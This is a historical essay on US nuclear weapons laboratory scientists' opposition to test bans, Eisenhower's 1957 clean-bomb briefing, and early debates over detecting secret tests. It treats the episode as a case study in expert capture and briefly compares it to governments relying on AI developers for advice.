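# Nuclear weapons laboratory scientists and the politics of test bans as a precedent for expert capture

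## Who were the weapons scientists, and what would a test ban have cost them?

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Scientists at government laboratories designed the devices, measured the results and used what they learned in the next design. From the mid-1950s, the directors of those laboratories told presidents and congressional committees that a test ban would endanger the country. Other physicists, some of whom had helped build the first bombs and still had access to the secret data, told the same officials that a ban would make the country safer. Outsiders could seldom check either side's claims because the evidence was classified. The argument lasted four decades, and enough of the record is now public to check many of those claims. This makes it an unusually well-documented case of a government taking technical advice from people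 whose institutions had a stake in the answer. Governments are in a similar position today with the companies that build advanced AI.

### What a nuclear test is for

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets a large share of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms such as deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen. Fusion needs extreme heat, so a thermonuclear weapon contains a fission bomb, called the primary, to set it off. In a technique called boosting, designers also put a little fusion fuel inside the primary. The fission reaction heats this fuel until it fuses and releases many neutrons, which split more atoms. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) conceded in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that even Livermore's designers did not fully understand boosting.

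That report, which three senior Livermore scientists wrote at the request of members of Congress, gives four reasons for testing. The first is to check whether existing weapons still work. The second is to prove new designs, including safer ones. In past accidents the conventional explosive in a bomb had gone off and scattered plutonium, and a less sensitive explosive behaved so differently that any weapon using it needed a redesign and new tests. The third is to expose missiles, sensors and radios to the radiation of a real explosion, which simulators only partly reproduce. The fourth is to let American designers find out what Soviet designers might be able to build.

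Miller and colleagues listed reliability first, understandably, since Congress had asked about it. But the tests had mostly served other purposes. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the United States carried out 1,030 tests of its own, 215 in the atmosphere and 815 underground, and the great majority of tests by all countries were for developing weapons or studying their effects. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives the same two purposes for American testing. By Livermore's own account, a weapon design went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in a life of about 20 years. A ban would therefore have affected new weapons most, though much of the later public argument was about old ones.

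### How Bravo made testing a public question

Few people outside government could see any harm to themselves from the tests until 1 March 1954. That day the United States fired a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, on a reef islet at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Because the bomb exploded at the surface, it threw up huge quantities of radioactive debris, much of which fell on inhabited islands. American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own personnel. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb of 1961 was more than three times as powerful but produced far less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground. National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reproduces much of the official correspondence that followed Bravo.

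The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, 14 miles outside the announced danger area. All 23 of its crew were contaminated, and one died that September. Officials had meant to keep the nature of the test secret, but they could not once the boat reached port. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had rejected the idea by the end of April. They argued that the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement.

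President Eisenhower was interested in stopping the tests, but his government was split. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that owned the weapons laboratories, fervently supported testing and played down the fallout. He either misjudged the health effects or misdescribed them. A later National Security Archive account cites an estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Strauss was both the official the public heard on whether testing was dangerous and the head of the agency that did the testing.

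### The laboratories and what they stood to lose

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the wartime bombs. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 with the backing of the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) traces Livermore's origin to August 1949, when the first Soviet test led Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, to push harder for a hydrogen bomb. Livermore was founded partly because Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the electronics and other parts that surround the nuclear explosive. The Atomic Energy Commission owned all three until 1975, and the Department of Energy owns them now. Throughout the test-ban dispute, the University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore under contract, so their bomb designers were formally university employees.

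The government kept two design laboratories so that each would compete with and check the other. They competed for warheads to design and tests to fire, but their directors usually took the same position on a ban. Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) reports that as late as 1993, of the 15 tests awaiting the energy secretary's approval, six were for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. The same article notes that the three laboratories were responsible for recommending whether the country needed any more tests before it stopped. Only the laboratories had the knowledge to draw up such a list, and they also had the most to lose if it was short.

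The moratorium of 1958–61, when the nuclear powers stopped testing without a treaty, is good evidence of what weapons scientists would have lost under a test ban, because Livermore's directors reported on it regularly to the government. *"11-4.1 Program Letters" Folder* contains a researcher's notes on those reports. In March 1958, some months before the pause, Teller had just become director and was complaining that Livermore had more promising ideas than its staff could pursue. By July 1959, the number of people working directly on tests had fallen from 350 to about 150. Teller thought that Livermore could still make "one or perhaps two generations" of progress in some kinds of weapon by doing more calculation and using fissile material more generously, but that progress would be far slower. In early 1960, he added that weapons based on really new ideas could not be developed at all without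 tests.

Yet Harold Brown, who followed Teller as director, wrote in January 1961 that the number of people designing and engineering weapons at the laboratory had stayed roughly constant. He expected no fall over the next two and a half years even if testing never resumed. The moratorium also created work, because the Pentagon's research agency paid for experiments on how to detect secret tests and Livermore did some of them. This is hard to reconcile with the crudest case against the laboratories, that their leaders were defending a payroll. Brown was writing to the agency that set the budget and had every reason to stress the damage, which makes his figures more believable. But they come from a pause that anyone could end at short notice, during which the AEC kept the laboratory on standby. A permanent treaty might have had a different effect. At Los Alamos the director, Norris Bradbury,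 expected a signed ban to shrink the weapons programme and was already considering expansion into accelerators, space research and solid-state physics.

Some projects could not move elsewhere. Livermore had high hopes for Plowshare, a programme begun in 1957 to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. By mid-1960 only one of its nuclear experiments, Gnome, had approval for construction, and budget cuts had ended some of the supporting work with chemical explosives. Brown hoped that one successful demonstration would "affect decisions on the budget". In the 1980s the projects at risk were weapons that would use a nuclear explosion to power a laser or a particle beam, part of President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Most of the extra money that Livermore received for testing went to these weapons. Miller and colleagues wrote that the test limits then under discussion would "virtually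 halt progress" on the most promising of them.

A test ban would also have threatened the designers' craft. Miller and colleagues called weapon design "largely an empirical science". Designers learned judgement by predicting a test's result, watching the test and finding out where the prediction had gone wrong. Miller and colleagues warned that without tests, this judgement might decay in as little as three to five years, as experienced people retired or left for other fields. This is a technical argument about the safety of relying on old weapons, but it also describes what a designer would personally lose. Anyone who believed the technical argument would have had trouble noticing whether the personal loss was influencing them too.

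### Four kinds of ban

How much of this the scientists stood to lose depended on the kind of ban the diplomats were considering, and people in the debate often did not distinguish between the kinds.

A moratorium is a pause in testing that governments declare without a treaty, which leaves it unclear whether tests will resume. Teller complained in March 1959 that staying ready to resume took people away from design, and said that a firm decision either way would free them.

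An atmospheric ban, such as the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, forbids tests in the air, in space and under water but allows them underground. It therefore restricted the laboratories much less than one might expect. The same letter of March 1959 shows that Livermore was planning to test underground even if atmospheric tests became legal again, partly because its leaders expected an atmospheric ban sooner or later. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, President Kennedy proposed the limited treaty once it was clear that development could continue underground and that a complete ban could not win ratification.

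A threshold ban allows underground tests up to a set size. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, found in government papers that officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered one in 1965 with a limit of seismic magnitude 4.75. The Atomic Energy Commission opposed a later version, he found, because it would "impose serious inhibitions" on underground testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a threshold treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which left room for a great deal of weapons work.

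A comprehensive ban covers nuclear explosions of every size in every environment. Laboratory leaders fought this kind of ban hardest. The 1996 treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in Medalia 2006, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*), so it also rules out projects like Plowshare. Even under a comprehensive ban, people could argue over what counts as an explosion. In a telegram to the AEC in August 1958, two months before the moratorium began, Teller proposed that a device releasing no more nuclear energy than its chemical explosive should count as an experiment and be allowed (Teller 1958, *TWX to General Starbird*). He also wanted permission for militarily useful explosions up to at least 100 tons of TNT, arguing that no realistic inspection system could detect them.

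The main episodes, with their outcomes, were these.

| Date | Episode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Bravo; first calls for a halt | Joint Chiefs reject a moratorium |
| 1957 | Laboratory leaders brief Eisenhower on clean bombs | Testing continues |
| 1958 | Eastern and Western experts meet in Geneva on detection | Agreed technical report |
| 1958–61 | Moratorium | Soviet Union, then United States, resume in September 1961 |
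| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Underground tests stay legal |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Limit of 150 kilotons |
| 1977–80 | Carter seeks a comprehensive ban | No treaty |
| 1987 | Dispute in Congress over stockpile reliability | Testing continues |
| 1992 | Congress votes to halt test funding | Last US test in September |
| 1993 | Energy secretary considers 15 further tests | None takes place |
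| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton signs |
| 1999 | Senate votes on the 1996 treaty | Rejection, 48 to 51 |

### Capture and its rivals

The word capture comes from the study of regulators who end up serving the industries they oversee. Here it is used somewhat more broadly, to mean that an expert's or official's judgement bends toward the interests of the institution that employs, funds or informs them, whether or not they notice. Capture does not require lying, and a claim that suited the laboratory is not enough to show it, since a director can sincerely say something true that also protects the budget. The question is what the same person would have concluded from the same data if the institution's interest had been the opposite. Whether a claim was true, whether it served the institution and whether its maker believed it therefore have to be judged separately.

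Laboratory scientists explained their opposition to a ban by saying that they knew more than their critics. They had seen weapons that looked sound on paper fall short in tests in Nevada, and secrecy kept them from showing their critics the evidence. On this account, their agreement is what one would expect from competent people looking at the same facts.

Selection offers another explanation. People who thought nuclear weapons work valuable took jobs at the laboratories and stayed, while people who doubted it went to universities or never applied. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, observed that an advocate of new weapons could point to the need to keep ahead of the other side without having to argue for the weapons' value. A physicist who held that view in 1952 had a good reason to join Livermore and no reason to abandon it there. The laboratory would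 then have ended up with like-minded staff without changing anyone's opinion.

A single piece of testimony will often fit all of these. In 1987 an advisory committee of the University of California spent many days at Los Alamos and Livermore, read classified material, talked with experienced designers and supported the laboratories' main technical points. Miller and colleagues presented this as independent confirmation and wrote that the committee's study went far deeper than any other independent review. The confirmation may have been independent and the evidence convincing, but the committee also advised the university that managed both laboratories, and it had learned much of what it knew from the people whose claims it was assessing.

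Comparing scientists is a better way to test whether secret knowledge, selection or capture explains the laboratories' view. If secret knowledge explains it, scientists with the same access but a different employer should mostly have agreed, and the laboratories' claims should have held up as the records opened, with errors about equally common in both directions. If selection explains it, scientists should have held their opinions before they took the jobs and kept them after moving elsewhere. If capture explains it, scientists' views should have shifted when they changed employer or role, and their errors should have favored whatever the laboratory needed at the time. A director should also have judged a ban less dangerous when the government offered the laboratory something in exchange, even though the physics had not changed.

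None of these signs is conclusive. Mistakes that lean one way can come from responsibility as well as from interest. A director is held responsible for a warhead that fails but never for an unnecessary test, so even a scrupulous director will ask for too many tests. Scientists who left years ago may disagree with former colleagues because their secret knowledge is out of date. And people who changed their minds may have left because of it, so the order of events matters a lot. A designer who came to favour a ban while still employed at a laboratory, with access to the latest data, is much harder to reconcile with the laboratories' own account than one who did so after ten years at a university.

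## What did laboratory leaders tell Eisenhower about clean bombs, and was it true?

On 24 June 1957, Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller went to the White House with Mark Mills, another senior Livermore physicist. In a 40-minute meeting, they told President Eisenhower that the United States could build hydrogen bombs that produced no fallout if testing continued. People called such a weapon a clean bomb, but specialists usually used the term for a thermonuclear weapon that draws most of its energy from fusion and so produces less fallout for its yield. Much of the trouble that followed came from the difference between these two meanings.

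Fallout had been the public's main reason for wanting the tests to stop since Bravo, but the clean bomb turned it into an argument for more testing. If the three men were right, a ban would leave both sides with weapons that produced more fallout than necessary. But other weapons scientists could check the physics, and some of the most telling doubts came from inside the two design laboratories.

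### Forty minutes with the president

Pressure to halt nuclear tests had been growing all spring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957) lists appeals from Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel peace laureate, in April and a petition from the chemist Linus Pauling on 3 June. Then on 14 June the Soviet delegate at the disarmament talks in London, Valerian Zorin, proposed suspending all tests for two or three years. An earlier Federation newsletter (1957) records that Zorin also offered control posts in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and the Pacific, under an international commission. The offer of inspection made the proposal harder to dismiss. The three physicists saw Eisenhower ten days after Zorin's proposal.

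The request for the visit came from Congress rather than from Strauss. In Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the historian Gregg Herken found that the three men had testified on Capitol Hill and that Representative Sterling Cole told Strauss about the testimony and the planned visit. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower likewise said that October that he had seen the men because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had asked him to.

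At a press conference on 3 July, Eisenhower gave the best short statement of what Lawrence and Teller had promised. He said they had told him "that eventually you could make completely clean bombs" and that existing bombs were already "96 per cent clean". The Atomic Energy Commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957) reprints his words.

The timetable was less definite. On 26 June, two days after the meeting, Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within the next few years. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, later said the public claim was that five or more years of further testing would produce completely clean weapons. On either schedule, the two- or three-year test suspension that Zorin had just offered would interrupt the work.

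The appeal was moral as well as technical, judging by how Eisenhower repeated it to reporters. He said the new bomb would have "no fallout to injure any civilian or any innocent bystanders". By this reasoning, people who stopped the tests would share responsibility for bystanders killed by fallout in a later war. This was a strong answer to critics such as Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner who had argued in *Life* magazine in May that indiscriminate force was unjust and that the country should stop testing multi-megaton bombs.

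Eisenhower took the argument further than his visitors wanted. At the end of the meeting he suggested that the United States might share the technology with "the other fellow". Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, to tell Eisenhower that sharing would not be a good idea. There was a humanitarian case for sharing, since in a war the fallout on American cities would come mainly from Soviet bombs. A White House proposal of the following February recommended sharing the principles of clean weapons for this reason. But explaining how to build a clean bomb would also have revealed a good deal about how to build any hydrogen bomb, and Teller thought the Soviet Union was the danger. His objection is therefore better evidence that he ranked the Soviet threat above reducing fallout than that his humanitarian argument for the clean bomb was a pretext.

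Teller and Lawrence spoke to the press straight after the meeting and described weapons that were 96% "pure". John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had also heard the scientists' appeal and was unconvinced. He wrote to Eisenhower, urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban, which was then that the United States would suspend tests as part of a wider disarmament agreement. In July Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, ridiculed the idea of a clean bomb, saying that no weapon could be clean if it did a dirty job. Eisenhower's aides reminded him of the remark in a *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957).

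### How a clean bomb works, and what it costs

Most of the radioactivity in fallout comes from fission. When a uranium or plutonium atom splits, the fragments are usually radioactive, while the main product of fusion is helium, which is not radioactive. So a bomb's fallout depends largely on its fission yield, the amount of its energy that comes from fission.

In a typical hydrogen bomb of the mid-1950s, fission happened in two places, the primary and a heavy uranium jacket around the fusion fuel. Common uranium will not sustain a chain reaction by itself, but the neutrons that fusion releases are energetic enough to split it. The jacket was therefore a cheap source of extra energy, often half the bomb's yield or more, and it also produced most of the fallout. Designers made the bomb cleaner by replacing the uranium with a heavy metal that does not split so readily, such as lead, but the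 primary still had to work by fission.

A clean bomb lost the energy that the uranium would have supplied. Bradbury, at Los Alamos, warned that making a bomb cleaner inevitably meant sacrificing yield. The warning reached AEC headquarters by 4 June, nearly three weeks before the White House meeting, but Strauss ignored it, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb. Herbert York, then director of Livermore and later a supporter of a test ban, expressed the same loss in terms of weight, calculating that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb. Herken cites York's letters to the AEC from October 1956 and July 1957 for this figure.

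A factor of three to five might be tolerable in a bomber, but the armed forces were moving to missiles, which could lift far less. Livermore's clean device, Zuni, weighed six tons, and Los Alamos's, Navaho, weighed more than eight. Both were much too big for the missiles then being planned. The design changes that reduced a bomb's total fallout could also increase the fission yield of its primary, which made the last few per cent harder to remove.

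Neither director wished to undermine the case for testing. Bradbury wanted the tests to continue, and York was running the laboratory that Lawrence had founded and that Teller was about to lead. Their reservations are good evidence that weapons scientists understood the limits of clean bombs in the summer of 1957, but the account that reached Eisenhower left those limits out.

### What 96% meant

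Eisenhower explained on 3 July that a 96% clean bomb had "only 4 per cent" of the fallout of "the original bomb". The weapons scientists meant something less flattering, that 96% of the bomb's energy came from fusion. The two meanings would match only if the original bomb had been all fission. If it had been half fission, reducing the fission share from 50% to 4% would leave 8% of the old fallout, twice as much as Eisenhower implied. That is still a very large reduction, and the slip may well have been his own.

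A low fission percentage can also mislead because hydrogen bombs are so large. A 10-megaton bomb that gets 95% of its energy from fusion still gets 500 kilotons from fission. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, all from fission, so the clean bomb would produce as much fission debris as about 33 Hiroshima bombs. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| 10-megaton bomb | Fission yield, or equivalent | Hiroshima bombs (15 kilotons each) |
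|---|---|---|
| Half its energy from fission | 5 megatons | 333 |
| 95% fusion | 0.5 megaton | 33 |
| 96% fusion | 0.4 megaton | 27 |
| No fission at all, burst on the ground | about 0.1 megaton | about 7 |

How much of this debris fell on people would depend on the weather and, as Bravo had shown, on whether the bomb burst at the surface.

The 96% figure was roughly right for the best test device. Navaho, fired in the Pacific in 1956, had drawn about 95% of its energy from fusion. In October 1957, Carson Mark of Los Alamos met Harold Brown and a colleague at Livermore to discuss how the government might demonstrate a clean bomb to foreign observers. Mark reported that the device would have to come close to "the magic number 96 percent" and so should be something like Navaho or a repeat of a design from the next test series. The phrase suggests that the people who would have to reproduce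 the figure saw it as a public commitment.

They also doubted that they could reproduce it in a smaller bomb. Darol Froman of Los Alamos told the Atomic Energy Commission that he was unhappy about using a small, untested clean device for the demonstration, because the fusion fuel might "fail to burn well" and fission would then supply a large fraction of the yield. In general, he expected large bombs to be cleaner than small ones. This mattered because the military case for clean weapons, as it developed over the following months, was mostly for using small ones.

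The 96% figure was wrong as a claim about weapons in the arsenal. Eisenhower once told reporters that the services were stocking up on the cleanest bomb they had, but John Morse, a naval captain on the AEC's staff, wrote in February 1958 that the stockpile contained no clean weapons.

### Why no bomb could be absolutely clean

In 1958, Bethe addressed the promise of a completely clean bomb in a secret memorandum to James Killian, Eisenhower's new science adviser (*Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*). He wrote that military planners most often expected to use a clean weapon in a ground burst against a hard target, such as a bunker. Neutrons from the explosion would then make the soil radioactive, and the fireball would carry the soil up and scatter it as fallout. Bethe put this radioactivity at 1% or more of what a pure fission weapon of the same yield would produce. Soil activity decays at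 a different rate from fission debris, but calculations at Los Alamos indicated that the difference was not very great.

For the 10-megaton bomb, 1% is equivalent to about 0.1 megaton of fission, or nearly seven Hiroshima bombs. Removing all the bomb's uranium and plutonium would not affect this amount, which would add to whatever fission remained. If the bomb were 95% fusion and burst on the ground, the total would be equivalent to at least 0.6 megaton of fission.

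Engineers could try to trap the neutrons with boron before they escaped, but one Livermore designer told Herken that boron absorbs neutrons only after something has slowed them down. A hydrogen-rich plastic would slow them, but in the explosion it would produce radioactive carbon, so, the designer said, the problem would remain.

Bethe's figure is consistent with the claim of 96%, since a bomb with 4% fission is still well above the floor. But it refutes the idea that eliminating the last 4% would give the country a weapon without fallout. Bethe concluded that a bomb cleaner than about 1% had no practical interest, and that nobody yet knew whether one was feasible. He could think of only one case where complete cleanliness might matter, the peaceful use of nuclear explosives. Even there, he thought that an explosion deep underground would offer other means of protection, and that the uncertain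 benefits did not justify further testing.

Teller had told Bethe that the leading authority on clean weapons was Harold Brown, who then headed Livermore's theoretical division. When Bethe talked to Brown, he found him "very skeptical" that anyone could develop a completely clean weapon. The difficulty was that nobody knew how to make a bomb's fusion fuel hot enough without a fission explosion in the primary. The Department of Energy later disclosed that a substantial investment in pure-fusion weapons had produced no credible design.

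Teller's referral is the best evidence in this episode that he was sincere. If he had known that the promise was empty, he would hardly have sent a critic to the colleague most able to say so. Brown worked at Livermore, knew the secret data and had as much to lose from a ban as his colleagues, yet he privately gave an opinion that did not help the laboratory. The laboratory's interest in testing had not stopped him from judging the physics soundly. That interest may have had more influence over whose judgement reached the president, although Congress, not Livermore, had asked for that meeting.

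### Livermore's dirtier bomb and the military's lack of interest

While Livermore's leaders were promoting clean bombs, the laboratory was developing a much dirtier one. In 1956 York told the AEC that his designers were close to a small, light hydrogen bomb that would fit in the narrow nose of a missile. Its fusion stage had a jacket of enriched uranium, which splits more readily than ordinary uranium. Herken writes that the jacket was expected to double the yield for a given weight but produce dramatically more fallout. This work led to the W-47, the warhead for the navy's Polaris submarine missile.

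The W-47 was also the weapon Teller most feared losing. In the spring of 1958 he worried that the government would cancel Hardtack, the coming series of Pacific tests, before Livermore could test the warhead. After Mills died that April, Teller asked Mills's widow to write and urge Eisenhower to complete the series in memory of her husband's conviction that testing must go on. A laboratory can honestly pursue clean and dirty weapons at the same time, but when Livermore had to choose between less fallout and less weight in a weapon the navy wanted, it chose less weight.

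The armed services would have made the same choice. Clean weapons were heavier and used nuclear material less efficiently, and war planners wanted as much destruction as each aircraft or missile could deliver. Much of the pressure for clean bombs therefore came from the AEC. On 14 February 1958 a White House aide, F. M. Dearborn, sent Eisenhower a paper by Morse, an officer of the AEC, which made the bombs, and recommended a stockpile of clean weapons "in all yield ranges". Morse conceded in the paper that "the military show little real interest in clean weapons" and that there would never be many of them unless policy changed and testing continued (Dearborn and Morse, 1958, *Memorandum to the President*).

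Dearborn wrote that Teller had "brilliantly presented" the case four days earlier in *Life*. The article, *The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests*, argued for the clean bomb, as did a book Teller published that year with Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist and Livermore consultant. Dearborn also hoped for a propaganda victory, because if the United States offered to make its weapons clean, the Soviet Union might appear to be the country threatening humanity by opposing further tests.

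Morse added a list of the justifications for testing then in use, each with the damaging reply it tended to provoke. One was "We test to retain laboratories and scientists," and the reply was that all nuclear weapons were immoral and all testing should stop. Morse classed this argument with others that persuaded nobody, though he did not call it false, and he offered the clean bomb as a better one. This comes as close as anything in the clean-bomb papers to an official admitting that the laboratories' survival was among the reasons for testing, and that the government should give a different reason.

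### The demonstration that never took place

On 3 July, Eisenhower said that because some people doubted what Lawrence and Teller had told him, he would invite any country to come to a future test and measure the fallout for itself. In September the AEC and the Defense Department announced that observers chosen by a United Nations agency would attend one of the Hardtack shots.

The laboratories found it much harder than Eisenhower had imagined to show observers that a bomb was clean. The observers would need to know both its total yield and its fission yield. Measuring the fireball would give the total yield without revealing much. The most convincing way to find the fission yield was radiochemistry, in which a team puts a known amount of a tracer in the bomb, then collects and analyses debris from the cloud. But Soviet scientists could also learn about the bomb's design from the debris,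 especially if they already knew its yields.

Mills favoured a less revealing method. The test team would fire a clean bomb and a conventional one of similar yield, send about 12 instrumented rockets through each cloud and compare the readings. This would have cost about a million dollars, and the AEC's staff thought it less convincing. They dismissed the simplest method, mapping where the fallout landed, because wind and weather would differ between shots. Duane Sewell of Livermore warned that measurements from two of the 1956 tests already showed how easily such maps could raise doubts. He did not think there was enough time before Hardtack to do a convincing job.

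Los Alamos was even less enthusiastic, and Froman reported that it was making no preparations. He added that observers could check their instruments against an ordinary fission bomb, but that the AEC might not want to admit it was testing "anything but clean bombs". Alvin Graves and William Ogle, two of the laboratory's leading test scientists, said the government could give away secrets, accept a weaker demonstration, or draw out the talks with the United Nations until Hardtack was over, and they recommended the last. They gave secrecy as their reason, and it was a real one. But the president had publicly offered to let outsiders test the laboratories' claim, and Graves and Ogle were advising the government to let that offer lapse.

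Livermore went on planning to fire a ten-ton device from a barge at Bikini. The scientists intended to surround the device with lead and with paraffin containing boron to reduce the radioactivity in the seawater. The shielding would have reduced the fallout, but observers would have been measuring a shielded device that no aircraft or missile could carry to a target.

By the spring of 1958 the claim had become a political liability. A Buffalo newspaper reported in April that Teller's influence with Eisenhower was fading after his "error" on the clean bomb. Senator Clinton Anderson, a member of the Joint Committee, said on television that the AEC would test some clean bombs if it really believed Strauss's statements. His criticism was not quite fair, since the AEC had fired clean devices in 1956 and had more in the Hardtack programme. Strauss replied with a public letter and a television appearance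 in which he in effect called Anderson a liar, and Anderson called him "the modern apostle of McCarthyism". The government cancelled the international demonstration that year, so nobody outside the programme ever measured a clean bomb.

### The case for taking clean bombs seriously

The engineering progress on clean bombs was real. Within a few years of Bravo, both laboratories had built very large devices that got most of their energy from fusion. Morse claimed that by 1958 clean weapons weighed less than dirty weapons of equal yield had weighed not long before. If he was right, the weight penalty might have kept shrinking, at least compared with older bombs. In a war fought with ground bursts, reducing the fission share from half to a twentieth could have saved a great many people downwind.

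The case for clean bombs was also strategic. American policy had relied on the threat of all-out nuclear retaliation, but once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, few people would believe that threat in a quarrel over a small country. Morse thought that the United States could not afford enough conventional forces to fight such wars, and that its allies feared American nuclear weapons almost as much as they feared Soviet aggression. Small, clean weapons might be usable on a battlefield without poisoning the people they were supposed to defend. This argument was part of a wider search for a strategy of limited war, which people inside the government were pursuing for reasons that had little to do with any laboratory's budget.

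The strategic argument for clean weapons weakens the moral one. Morse considered the objection that cleaner weapons would make war more likely. He rejected it for all-out war, but for limited war he answered "yes", because clean weapons would free the United States from many of the restraints on a nuclear response. He regarded this as an advantage. Eisenhower had told the public about a bomb that would spare bystanders, but one of its main attractions to the people promoting it was that a president would be readier to use it. Morse also noted that clean weapons could theoretically be converted back into dirty ones.

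### How far the meeting moved Eisenhower

The laboratory leaders' promise of clean bombs strongly influenced Eisenhower for about two days, and he repeated it without qualification at his press conference on 26 June. By 3 July he was calling it a "contention" and inviting other countries to test it.

Eisenhower had challenged Strauss on nuclear weapons even before the meeting. In August 1956 he told Strauss that the country could accept a test ban, because the physicist Isidor Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. In May 1957, when Strauss brought him the AEC's programme for the coming year, he asked whether the remodelling of weapons had reached the stage of "overrefining", according to the *Memorandum of Conference With the President* (1957). When Strauss defended very large bombs at a briefing on Hardtack, Eisenhower reminded him that a 40-megaton weapon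 would do only about 50 per cent more damage than a 10-megaton one. The distance that blast effects reach grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so four times the yield extends it by a factor of about 1.6.

On 9 August, less than seven weeks after the scientists' visit, Eisenhower called Strauss in to discuss the length of a possible test suspension. Strauss wanted to limit it to 12 months, partly because of its effect on the laboratories. Eisenhower preferred 24 months. In *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Strauss (1957) recorded that the president accepted his arguments about the laboratories as valid but thought him "unduly pessimistic", and added that there had been enough "public policy making by scientists".

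Strauss did not record which scientists Eisenhower meant. Eisenhower may have been thinking of Pauling and the other petitioners as well as Teller and Lawrence. But he made the remark to Strauss, who spoke for the laboratories, while overruling an argument about them. Strauss also had no reason to invent a rebuke to himself.

Eisenhower gave up little by the decision at the time. The suspension would have been part of a larger disarmament agreement, and before the meeting Dulles had reassured Strauss, "Of course, this is not going to happen," explaining that the Russians would not accept the other terms. Eisenhower also approved Hardtack at the meeting, though he asked Strauss to reduce the number of shots and shorten the series. The London talks failed soon afterwards, and testing continued for another year. The clean bomb had given the government a better public argument during that time,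 but it had not persuaded Eisenhower that a halt would be a mistake.

That October, Rabi told Eisenhower in person that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower replied that both men were eminent in their field, and Rabi agreed. The president then asked whether the various groups of scientists respected one another. This was a sensible question for a layman choosing between experts, but Rabi answered only that they had all known each other for twenty years or more. Within weeks Eisenhower had brought a committee of scientists into the White House to advise him separately from the AEC.

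## Could secret tests be detected, and why did the experts disagree?

According to the State Department's record, Rabi told Eisenhower on 29 October 1957 that his group only wanted the idea of stopping nuclear tests studied. Eisenhower had just remarked that scientists from the various groups should meet to consider whether a country could test without being detected. A ban that the Soviet Union could secretly break might leave the United States worse off than no ban, so for the next six years much of the argument about stopping tests was about seismology. Weapons scientists had an advantage in that argument because they knew how a country would cheat, but they also had a stake in the answer.

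### A second source of advice

Rabi's group advised the Office of Defense Mobilization, a planning agency. Physicists had seldom been able to speak to a president directly. Physics Today's *Eisenhower, Scientists, and Sputnik* quotes Rabi as recalling that "No one here had access to Roosevelt or Truman." The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November Eisenhower brought the group into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his science adviser. Eisenhower now had advice on weapons that did not come through the AEC.

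That winter Eisenhower complained about how much the experts disagreed. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, trusted one group of scientists, while Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, trusted another. In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if tests stopped, and whether a halt could be monitored. Hans Bethe chaired the panel that carried out the study.

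Four of the 11 members of Bethe's panel came from the weapons laboratories: Harold Brown and Herbert York from Livermore, and Carson Mark and Roderick Spence from Los Alamos. The rest, apart from Bethe himself, came from the AEC, the Defense Department, the air force and the CIA, so nobody could fairly say that the laboratories' opponents had packed the panel. All 11 endorsed the report, which Killian (1958) forwarded on 28 March in *Transmittal of Report*. They thought a practical system could detect and identify any Soviet or Chinese explosion except some small ones underground. It would need about 70 stations on Soviet and Chinese soil, mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious places, and occasional flights over both countries.

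Lay (1958), in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, circulated the technical appendices to a handful of agencies. In them, the air force's detection office estimated that the system would cost $100 million to build and perhaps $30 million a year to run. It also estimated that each year the stations would be unable to distinguish about 300 earthquakes in the two countries from explosions of one kiloton or more, but only about 35 from explosions of five kilotons or more.

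The panel did not think a ban required certainty of catching every test. The risk of exposure might be enough to deter Soviet leaders, and it would grow quickly if they needed several tests. The panel cited an intelligence estimate that the Soviets, if they badly needed to test, would probably denounce the moratorium openly and blame the West.

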